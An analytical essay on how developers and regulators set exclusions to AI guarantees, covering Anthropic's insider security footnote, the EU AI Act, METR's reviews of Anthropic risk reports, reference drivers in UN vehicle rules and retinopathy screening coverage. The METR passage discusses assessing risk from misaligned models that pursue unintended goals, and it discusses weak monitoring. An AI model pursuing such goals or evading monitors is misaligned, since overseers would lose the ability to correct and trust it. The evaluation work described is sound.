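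Somebody from Anthropic answered that this threat was out of scope, because people at a data centre with access to the machines were insiders too. Habryka had asked a number of people, many with some background in security, and none had read "insider" that way. They thought the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people, while Habryka estimated that the wider reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Another comment from Anthropic's side treated partners' employees as in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. So even people at the company had not settled on one reading, and the number of potential thieves excluded from the guarantee differed by a factor of at least 20 depending on the reading.

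### What later versions did with the exclusion

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports covering all of Anthropic's released models. None of the company's summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3, the last of which took effect on 26 May 2026, mentions insiders. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but lists none for 3.0, so the public record of changes doesn't show what happened to the footnote in that version. An evaluator shouldn't infer from these gaps that Anthropic returned to the broader promise of version 2.1, or that the 2025 exclusion still applies word for word.

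The rewrite also made the exclusion less important as a condition of release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin complained that version 3 abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value here because detailed security promises are hard to write in advance, as the insider footnote shows. But if a company no longer promises to stop when it misses a standard, whether the standard is narrow or broad makes little difference to what it releases.

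Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic published that framework to comply with California's SB-53, which makes the framework enforceable by fines. A developer can exclude cases from enforcement by making its commitments about them outside the legally enforceable document.

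Version 3.2 gave outsiders somewhat more say. The Trust can now request an external review of a risk report, and it can approve the company's choice of reviewers.

### The EU AI Act: a legal exclusion that the provider applies

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, legislators define the categories, and the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, largely decides which one the system belongs in. Much of that decision depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Because advertising counts, a provider can't write "academic text only" in the manual while promoting a detector like Workado's for marketing copy.

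Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. Systems intended for those uses are normally high-risk, and their providers must manage risks (including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse), keep records and allow for human oversight. A general-purpose text classifier that isn't intended for any of those uses is outside this category. If an employer adapts it to rank job applicants, Article 25 treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer is then responsible for the excluded use, whereas most terms of service leave nobody responsible for the uses they exclude.

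Article 6(3) adds an exclusion within the list. A provider may judge that its system isn't high-risk, although it is meant for a listed use, if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of four conditions has to hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a draft.
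- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and doesn't replace or influence the human judgement without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people.

The provider first decides for itself whether its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, and no authority has to approve that decision. But the provider must document its assessment before it sells the system, give the document to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect a wrong classification can investigate under Article 80 and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. The European Commission may amend the four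 conditions for exemption, provided it doesn't reduce the overall level of protection.

This is better than a company policy in at least one respect, because the law requires the provider to justify the exclusion in writing before the sale. An evaluator who asks when the provider fixed its exclusion should be able to get a dated answer, at least through an authority. The requirement works less well in doubtful cases. For example, the provider of a tool that summarises job applications for a recruiter might call the summarising preparatory work. But if the recruiter reads only the summaries, the tool strongly influences who gets an interview, and an authority is unlikely to find out unless somebody complains or the authority checks a sample of registrations.

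The duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The duties from which Article 6(3) exempts providers don't apply yet, so there is little evidence about how honestly providers will use the exemption.

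### What an outside evaluator has to see

An outside evaluator is meant to offset the developer's conflict of interest, but can do so only if it knows enough of what the developer knows. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, on terms that varied between reviews. Anthropic modelled its scaling policy on a kind that METR introduced, so METR has an interest in such policies working.

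Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It has separate sections on unreleased models, redactions, and considerations outside the scope of the misalignment argument, so an evaluator would find exclusions in at least three places.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

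The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitoring system misses could help somebody evade it. Even so, the examples left in the public version were no longer a fair sample.

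This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could see what Anthropic had cut from the public version but not what it had left out of both. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. That is reassuring about this review, although readers know it only because METR disclosed the terms.

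The terms soon changed. In a Japanese news report, Akinai Kanehiro (2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

The first results of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't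 discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though they can't check it.

A number in the August report shows how much wording can conceal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

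The number two matters because Anthropic had clarified in April that its threshold for automated AI research referred to a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it made a doubtful case look clear.

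These reviews suggest what an evaluator should ask for before agreeing to judge an exclusion:

- **The excluded cases themselves.** A summary isn't enough, because the developer chooses what goes into it. If there are too many cases to read, the evaluator should draw the sample.
- **The unredacted report, next to the public one.** For a review in March 2026, METR received a version of an earlier risk report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. Seeing exactly what a company removes makes it possible to judge whether the cuts all favour the company.
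- **Dated drafts and decisions.** In the insider case, these would show whether Anthropic's security met the old footnote on 13 May 2025.
- **Access to records beyond the report**, such as monitoring logs and the staff who run the monitoring. Without it, the evaluator can check the developer's argument but can't find a case that the developer overlooked.
- **The right to publish** the terms of access, the existence of any redactions and whether they affected the conclusions.

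An evaluator's own documents need a version history too. In May 2026, METR published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. It described the differences in an appendix. If METR had replaced the first review with the second, readers couldn't have seen which criticisms came before Anthropic's changes.

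## Testing the claim that no human could have coped

Once an evaluator knows who set an exclusion and when, the next step is to test whether it is justified. In automated driving, the most natural exclusion is for conditions that no human could handle, such as the white-out snow, flooded roads and glare ice that may stop even a Level 5 car. SAE International sets that limit by what a "typically skilled human driver" could manage, and hardly anyone would object to a car stopping until a white-out passes.

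These examples concern whether to drive at all. An evaluator can compare a car's decision to stop with what other traffic did on the same road at the same time. If most drivers were still getting through safely at 30 km/h, the snow wasn't beyond a typically skilled driver. An exclusion for "flooded" roads needs to specify a depth, since the word could describe anything from a long puddle to a river. Waymo has already issued a recall over flooded roads.

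Carmakers and regulators apply the same reasoning to single collisions. For example, a carmaker may argue that another driver swerved so late that nobody could have braked in time. This is harder to check because nobody can rerun the moment with a person at the wheel. Instead, evaluators usually simulate the situation with a reference driver, a mathematical model of a human driver. If the model also crashes, they count the collision as unpreventable.

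### Which human?

The result depends on which human the model represents. The average driver in crash statistics is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a benchmark based on that average sets a low standard. A careful driver is sober and watches the road. An expert also has unusual skill, and the best recorded performance may also partly reflect luck. SAE International's phrase "typically skilled" specifies the driver's ability but not whether the driver is paying attention.

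Suppose a truck drops a ladder on a motorway. A professional test driver might stop in time, while a careful commuter would clip the ladder and someone reading a message would hit it at full speed. It would then be false to say that no human could have avoided the ladder, although it may well be true that most drivers would have hit it. If a company means only that most drivers would have hit it, it should say so.

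There is a reasonable case for a benchmark below the best human. No individual driver matches every lucky escape on record, and a carmaker required to do so might build cars that brake at every slight movement in the next lane. But human reaction time includes moving a foot from one pedal to another, which a computer doesn't need to do, so it is an odd excuse for a machine.

### Regulation 157 and its two reference drivers

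*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains an unusually detailed official definition of the human driver. It governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

The regulation sets specific rules for some situations. For instance, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, and it must avoid a car that cuts in ahead if the gap satisfies a formula. In other situations, it must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex offers two reference drivers for deciding which collisions such a person could prevent. They cover a car that cuts in, a car that leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, and a car ahead that brakes suddenly.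 Both are guidance that carmakers don't have to use.

Two other passages limit the excuse. The regulation requires the car to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, whatever a human could have done. Under the annex, automated systems are also expected to prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards. A carmaker that proves no human could have avoided a crash should therefore also show that its own system couldn't have.

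In a cut-in, the first reference driver works like this:

1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of its lane without causing any response.
2. Once it goes further, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 s passes before the driver can start to brake.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 s.
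5. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to about 7.6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

The model's driver never steers. The braking figure assumes a road friction of 1.0, so the model as published is little use for the snow and ice in SAE International's examples.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no source for these numbers. They found some background in a 2022 document from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, whose members make cars that the model may help to judge. The numbers may still be right, but this is a good reason to check them against real drivers.

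The second reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, tries to predict the cut-in by estimating whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, will reach the automated car's path before the automated car has gone past. If so, and if the gap is too short for comfort, it waits 0.75 s and then brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. It can't brake as hard as the first driver, so any advantage has to come from braking earlier.

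### How large a gap does the first driver need?

Suppose an automated car is closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a slower car that begins to cut in. In the 1.15 s before the first reference driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 m and the closing speed falls to about 7.7 m/s. Removing the remaining speed takes 7.7² ÷ (2 × 7.6), or about 3.9 m. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when the other car leaves its wandering zone.

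A driver who reacts half a second sooner than the reference driver and brakes equally hard needs about 16 m, which is 5 m less (0.5 s × 10 m/s). If the other car moves over 18 m ahead, the reference driver hits it but the quicker driver doesn't. Whether the regulation's guidance excuses the automated car for that collision therefore depends on a half-second difference in the modelled driver's reaction time.

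In metres and seconds, the gap needed for a closing speed *v* and a time *R* before braking starts is about (*R* + 0.3) × *v* + *v*² ÷ 15.2 − 0.1. The next table applies this formula to three reaction times. The 0.2 s for a machine is only an assumption, chosen to show how much difference a fast computer could make.

| Time before braking starts | Gap needed at 5 m/s | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
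| 1.15 s (first reference driver) | 9 m | 21 m | 55 m |
| 0.65 s (half a second quicker) | 6 m | 16 m | 45 m |
| 0.2 s (assumed for a machine) | 4 m | 11 m | 36 m |

At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the disputed cut-ins are those with gaps between 45 and 55 m, a band twice as wide as at 10 m/s. To find out how many real collisions fall in this band, an evaluator would need a record of the gaps at which people cut in.

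The regulation's binding formula narrows the band in some cases. It applies when the other car keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s by the time its tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The automated car must then avoid the collision if the time to collision at that point is more than *v* ÷ 12 + 0.35 s, where *v* is the closing speed in m/s. At 10 m/s this is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The gap shrinks by 7.2 m in 0.72 s, so it was about 19 m when the movement became visible. If the movement becomes visible just as the other car leaves its wandering zone, the formula therefore rules out the excuse between 19 and 21 m but not between 16 and 19 m.

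The formula does not cover cut-ins visible for less than 0.72 s. For these, the carmaker has to rely on the general standard of a competent and careful driver. It may use the reference drivers as guidance, but the first of them does worst on quick cut-ins.

### Thirty-eight escapes by real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both reference drivers on real near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. In each case, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time to avoid a crash.

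The researchers reconstructed the other car's path by marking its position in the video by hand, and corrected the distances with radar where they could. They then deleted the volunteer's braking, so the simulated car kept a constant speed until the reference driver being tested took over to brake. The other car always followed its original path.

| | First reference driver | Second reference driver |
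|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the volunteer | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

None of the four cases where the first driver never braked ended in a collision. In three, the time to collision stayed above the 2 s threshold, and in the fourth, the simulated car had already begun to pass the other car.

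The team also ran every case with no braking at all, and only 24 of the 38 ended in a crash. The other 14 therefore don't test a driver's ability to avoid collisions. The first reference driver crashed in 13% of the remaining 24. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 32%.

All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast. The first reference driver responds only to the other car's position, and its delays stay the same regardless of urgency. Real drivers seem to use more information. The volunteers began to slow down while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of cases, compared with 35% for the first reference driver.

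The second reference driver avoided every crash, but partly because it braked too readily. In five cases it braked more than 2 s before the volunteer did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A regulator that used it as the benchmark might count some collisions as preventable that no careful person would have prevented, because the reference driver had already slowed down for a slight drift that people sensibly ignore. An automated car that copied it could annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

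Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first driver is neither competent nor careful and that the second may be overly careful. Both conclusions seem right for cut-ins, but the evidence has some weaknesses.

### The study's own exclusions

The 38 cases came from an original 685. An earlier student project had taken the first 209 with usable data and cut them to 51. It dropped cases at very low speed, on bends, with poor data, or where the other car was hard to see. It also dropped cases that didn't look dangerous on video, where the driver had steered instead of braking, or where distraction had contributed. Nobody kept a full count of the cases dropped for each reason. Olleja and colleagues then dropped 13 more, 11 because the view or the video was too poor for a detailed reconstruction and 2 because they couldn't identify when the driver had begun to respond.

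The volunteers have a perfect record because the sample contains only near-crashes. Any reference driver that differs from them, even one just as good on average, could crash in a case where the volunteer happened to do well. The effect is probably small, because only 3 of the original 685 events were crashes. The claim that a collision was unpreventable is still false if even one person prevented it.

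The volunteers were also young. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers, and young drivers tend to be slower at spotting hazards. SHRP2 identified near-crashes mostly from harsh braking or swerving, so it would have missed people who noticed the danger early and slowed gently. On the other hand, the sample left out distracted drivers, which made it better than ordinary traffic in that respect. Olleja and colleagues think the volunteers were, on balance, average drivers or somewhat worse. If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should have braked before they did, but the first reference driver usually braked half a second after them.

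The half second may be a little too large. The researchers counted the volunteer's response as starting when the car was slowing by 0.2 m/s², which a driver could cause just by lifting off the accelerator. The reference driver goes straight to the brakes. This difference wouldn't explain the three crashes, though.

The study covers only cut-ins on US roads, so it doesn't show how well either model handles the regulation's other two situations. It also left out other traffic, and some volunteers may have slowed for a reason the reconstruction didn't include.

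### What the reference drivers leave out

Neither reference driver can steer, though real drivers sometimes avoid a crash by changing lanes. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026), at the European Commission's research centre, added an evasive lane change to one of the Regulation 157 models. This made the benchmark more demanding, especially where the difference in speed was large. The manoeuvre needs an empty lane, so an evaluator who uses this benchmark should check what was beside the car.

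A larger omission is what the driver did before the emergency. Suppose an automated car enters thick fog at 110 km/h and a stopped truck appears 40 m ahead. No human could stop in that distance, but a careful human would have slowed down when the fog began. If the replay starts when the truck appears, every reference driver crashes, and the evaluator excuses the car for a mistake it made a minute earlier. Regulation 157 separately requires the car to adapt its speed to the weather and to anticipate what other road users may do. An evaluator should therefore test whether a careful driver would have got into the situation.

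### Limits based on observed braking

The University of Michigan's Mcity test centre sets its limit at the hardest braking in its data on human drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this limit to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, mainly in simulation. For cut-ins, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid each possible collision and compared this with how hard people had braked in recorded cut-ins. They sorted the cases into five levels: trivial, low, medium, high and infeasible. High-risk cases need harder braking than 99% of the human braking recorded, and infeasible cases need harder braking than any recorded.

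The team drew its test cases only from the low, medium and high levels. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of tests, and it sets a stricter standard than the average driver. But people seldom brake as hard as they can, so the hardest braking in a set of mostly ordinary cut-ins may be well below what a person could do in an emergency. Adding more drivers to the dataset can also only raise the maximum, so some "infeasible" cases would probably become feasible with more data.

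Autoware.Universe passed the cut-in test, with no collisions in 36 cases that the team ran three times each. The team ran no tests at the infeasible level, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform there. The system over-reacted to the other car in 81% of cases, rather like the second UN reference driver, so a count of collisions alone would have made it look better than it was.

Liu and colleagues also measured safety without judging what is humanly possible. They ran the system through simulated city traffic and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate in Michigan of 3.00 per million miles. Both rates include crashes that nobody could have prevented, so there is no need to remove them. However, the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison can't show whether a particular collision was preventable.

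### Limits based on the last chance to act

An evaluator can also ignore human ability and find the last moment when the car could still have avoided the collision. Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) built such a test in *BADAS-3.0* from 100 dashcam recordings of collisions and near-misses. They cut each recording at the last point where the driver could have avoided the collision, then asked a driving model to plan the next few seconds.

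They paired 89 of the recordings with an earlier, hazard-free stretch of the same clip, in which the model had to avoid braking or swerving unnecessarily. The drivers in the recordings passed only 45% of these pairs because they crashed in the rest, which means more than half had collisions that were still avoidable when the recording stopped. The sample deliberately includes many crashes, so these results don't show how often drivers in general fail. But they do show that a driver's failure to avoid a collision is poor evidence that it was unavoidable.

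The hazard-free clips are also useful for testing benchmarks. A simple rule of always braking at 6 m/s² avoided 98 of the 100 incidents, which would make it look like a very good driver. But it also braked in 93% of the hazard-free clips. A similar check would show how much of the second UN driver's perfect record comes from braking too readily.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Olleja and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks also consider a reference driver from Waymo called NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired road user with their Eyes ON the conflict". It represents someone who is sober and watching the right part of the road. In the model, this driver expects other road users to act in certain ways and begins to respond when events contradict those expectations.

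This could fix the main fault in the first UN driver. A car that darts sideways contradicts a driver's expectations sooner than one that drifts, so the response can come sooner too, whereas the UN driver waits 1.15 s in both cases. An always attentive driver is also a stricter standard than an average one. But an attentive driver who lacks skill, such as a novice, might still respond badly.

Waymo built the NIEON model, which would be used to judge Waymo's own cars. An evaluator should therefore treat it like any other benchmark that a developer has proposed, and test it on near-crashes that Waymo didn't use to build it.

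### Regulation 185: the maker explains its human

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved a regulation for automated driving, now numbered UN Regulation 185. It covers systems from Level 3 upwards, which includes far more than lane keeping on motorways. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) shortened this to a "competent human driver", which is a weaker standard because a competent driver can still be reckless.

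The regulation isn't in force yet. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do.

Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record from the UN commission that hosts the forum, reports that the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. This leaves "competent and careful" open to a wide range of interpretations.

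The UK proposed a partial remedy on 31 May, an amendment to the accompanying guidance that is summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). It would clarify that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the human standard, allowing for differences between countries. They could use a reference driver or an approach based on the system's behaviour. An apparently later version of the document adds that no single approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine several. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers, which is important because the 38 near-crashes were so heavily selected.

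The guidance isn't final either. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) includes a plan to consider the guidance for adoption in March 2027.

Flexibility has advantages, because a poor model can end up in an official text, as Regulation 157 shows, and good driving in Naples may differ from good driving in Oslo. But Olleja and colleagues could find the faults in the Regulation 157 models only because the UN had published every parameter. If a manufacturer puts its own reference driver in a safety case that only the approval authority reads, outsiders can't repeat that test. The UK's proposal would be much more useful if manufacturers had to publish their explanation along with the model.

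Approval authorities may also lack a way to check some requirements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of vehicle rules, lists a UK paper from September that found no specific provision for assessing some requirements in Regulation 185.

### How to replay the excused cases

An evaluator who wants to test the excuse needs the cases to which the maker applied it. The replay then goes as follows:

1. Obtain the full recording of every excused collision, starting well before the danger appeared. A shorter clip may begin at the point where the collision had become unavoidable.
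2. Choose the human benchmarks and fix their parameters before running anything. A reasonable set would include both UN drivers, an attentive driver such as NIEON and a version that can steer. Each should also run with its reaction time half a second shorter and half a second longer.
3. Test every benchmark on hazard-free recordings, and drop or correct any that brakes for nothing.
4. Remove the automated car's own response from each case and replay the case with no response at all. If the reconstructed collision then disappears, the car's own response may have caused it, and "no human could have coped" is the wrong excuse.
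5. Replay the remaining cases with each benchmark, first from the start of the emergency and then from early enough for a careful driver to have slowed down.
6. Look for real drivers who faced similar gaps, closing speeds and sideways speeds, in a collection such as SHRP2. Where there are none, put volunteers in a driving simulator. Include people who crashed as well as people who escaped, or the humans will look better than they are.
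7. Check whether the automated system itself could have avoided the collision, given what its sensors had detected and how quickly it can brake.

The benchmarks will give different results for some cases, and the evaluator should report the differences instead of picking one benchmark. Suppose a maker reports 2 preventable collisions and excuses another 30. In the replay, every benchmark avoids 5 of the 30, some but not all avoid 13, and none avoids the other 12. The number of preventable collisions then rises from 2 to between 7 and 20, depending on which benchmark is used. The claim that "no human could have avoided it" is fair only for the 12 collisions that no benchmark avoided, and under Regulation 157 the maker would still have to show that its car couldn't have avoided them either.

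## Measuring how much real use counts as out of scope

An exclusion can be fair and still apply so often that the guarantee is of little use, so the evaluator has to estimate how much of real use the guarantee covers. Customers lose almost nothing if a carmaker excuses one unavoidable collision in a million trips, but a clinic can't plan around a medical system's accuracy on two-thirds of patients if the system gives no result for the rest.

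Several research groups have measured this share for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina and can cause blindness. In AI screening, a nurse photographs the back of each eye and software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. The usual exclusion is for "ungradable" photographs, which are too dark, blurred or incomplete to judge.

### Two early counts

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

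The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 892 completed all the procedures. Of these, 40 lacked a grading from the specialist centre that supplied the correct answers, which left 852. The software rejected the photographs of another 33. Among the remaining 819, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%.

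The published coverage figure, 96.1%, is 819 out of 852. This is a fairer measure of the software than the share of everyone enrolled, which is 91.0%, because the software had nothing to do with the missing gradings. However, the accuracy figures describe only that 91.0% of enrolled patients.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's system in Thailand by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics. They found that the clinics struggled to produce photographs of the quality the model required. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

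Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and the trip was unnecessary. Slow internet connections also reduced the number of patients who could be screened, which a count of rejected images leaves out. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

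The team later had eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of having the system automatically refer everyone with such an image (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This made exclusion much less burdensome, though it didn't raise the software's coverage.

### Sampling real cases

To estimate coverage, an evaluator can:

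1. draw a random sample of real cases;
2. apply the written exclusion to each one, without knowing whether the system got it right;
3. count the cases that fall outside, and separately those on which reasonable people disagree;
4. break the count down by user group and site.

The sample should include everyone who came to be screened, even if their images never reached the software. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. Staff couldn't obtain images for 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228, so only 555 patients, or 63.4%, got a result. A calculation based only on the software's log would leave out the 92 and give a coverage of 71%.

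Sample size matters most for the breakdown. For a coverage *c* and a random sample of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). With 400 cases and 80% coverage, the margin is 4 percentage points. A site that contributed only 40 of those cases has a margin of 12 points, so the evaluator may need to sample extra cases from small sites. A few hundred submissions would also have been enough to estimate what share of the text Workado's customers checked was academic.

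Google's screening programme in India is a good example of repeated sampling. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sampled photographs at random about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, while the system screened about 600,000 people. The software had rejected 20.9% of the photographs in the final sample, which covered 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Quarterly samples can reveal a drop in coverage after a clinic changes its cameras or staff, which a single test before launch can't.

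Applying the exclusion takes judgement, because "ungradable" has no sharp boundary. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) had two experts check the photographs taken at ten Danish practices. They classed an image as ungradable if either expert said so, which made 18.6% of the images ungradable. But the experts disagreed about 10.8% of the images, which implies that both called only about 8% ungradable. The software can also report poor quality, but it flagged none of the images. Coverage was therefore 81%, 92% or 100%, depending on who applied the exclusion and how they settled disagreements.

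*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, reports an even larger gap between software and people. The AI accepted 682 of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 of them ungradable. Such high coverage may only mean that the software doesn't recognise bad photographs, so its ability to recognise them needs a separate test.

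The result can also depend on whether one counts photographs or patients. Brant and colleagues sampled one photograph per patient, but the programme referred anyone with at least one ungradable eye. If the software rejects 20.9% of left eyes and 20.9% of right eyes, the share of patients with at least one rejected eye could be anywhere from 20.9%, if both eyes are always rejected together, to 41.8%, if they never are. Coverage by patient is then between 58% and 79%. Some software, such as EyeArt, reports both eyes as ungradable if either one is. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, which tested EyeArt in Oslo, avoided this by uploading the same images for both eyes.

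It also helps to record the reason for each missing result. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study of Google's system, 31.5% of 7,651 patients got a referral, but that figure combines eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. A clinic can reduce the number of ungradable images with better lighting, but not the number of patients with eye disease.

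### Who falls outside

An average coverage figure can hide a group that the system serves badly. In the Indian sample, the software rejected the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60 but only 14.9% of the others. A clinic where 70% of patients are over 60 should expect the software to reject the photographs of about 27% of its patients (0.7 × 32.5% + 0.3 × 14.9%), rather than the sample's average of 20.9%. An evaluator can use the same calculation to adapt a published figure to any site whose mix of patients is known, if its cameras and staff are similar.

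Age matters partly because older people have smaller pupils and more cataracts, which cloud the lens. In Karlsburg, IDx-DR produced a result for only 32% of patients whose smaller pupil was under 3 mm. Patients with a result averaged 46 years old, compared with 61 for those whose images it rejected and 64 for those without a full set of images.

Patients with severe disease were also more likely to be left out. Staff got no images from about a third of the Karlsburg patients with severe retinopathy, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. The severe group was small (fewer than 70 people for either eye), but evaluators should worry about this pattern most, because the system's sensitivity is then measured without many of the sickest people.

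The American trial had a similar imbalance by race. By its published counts, 12.8% of Black participants had no analysable result, compared with 6.2% of everyone else. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but they divided participants into many small categories. A simple test comparing Black participants with all others suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials. That test ignores differences between sites, and the people without a result include 40 who lacked a reference grading. It's therefore unclear whether the software was responsible, but a regulator should have asked for a breakdown by race of the 33 software rejections.

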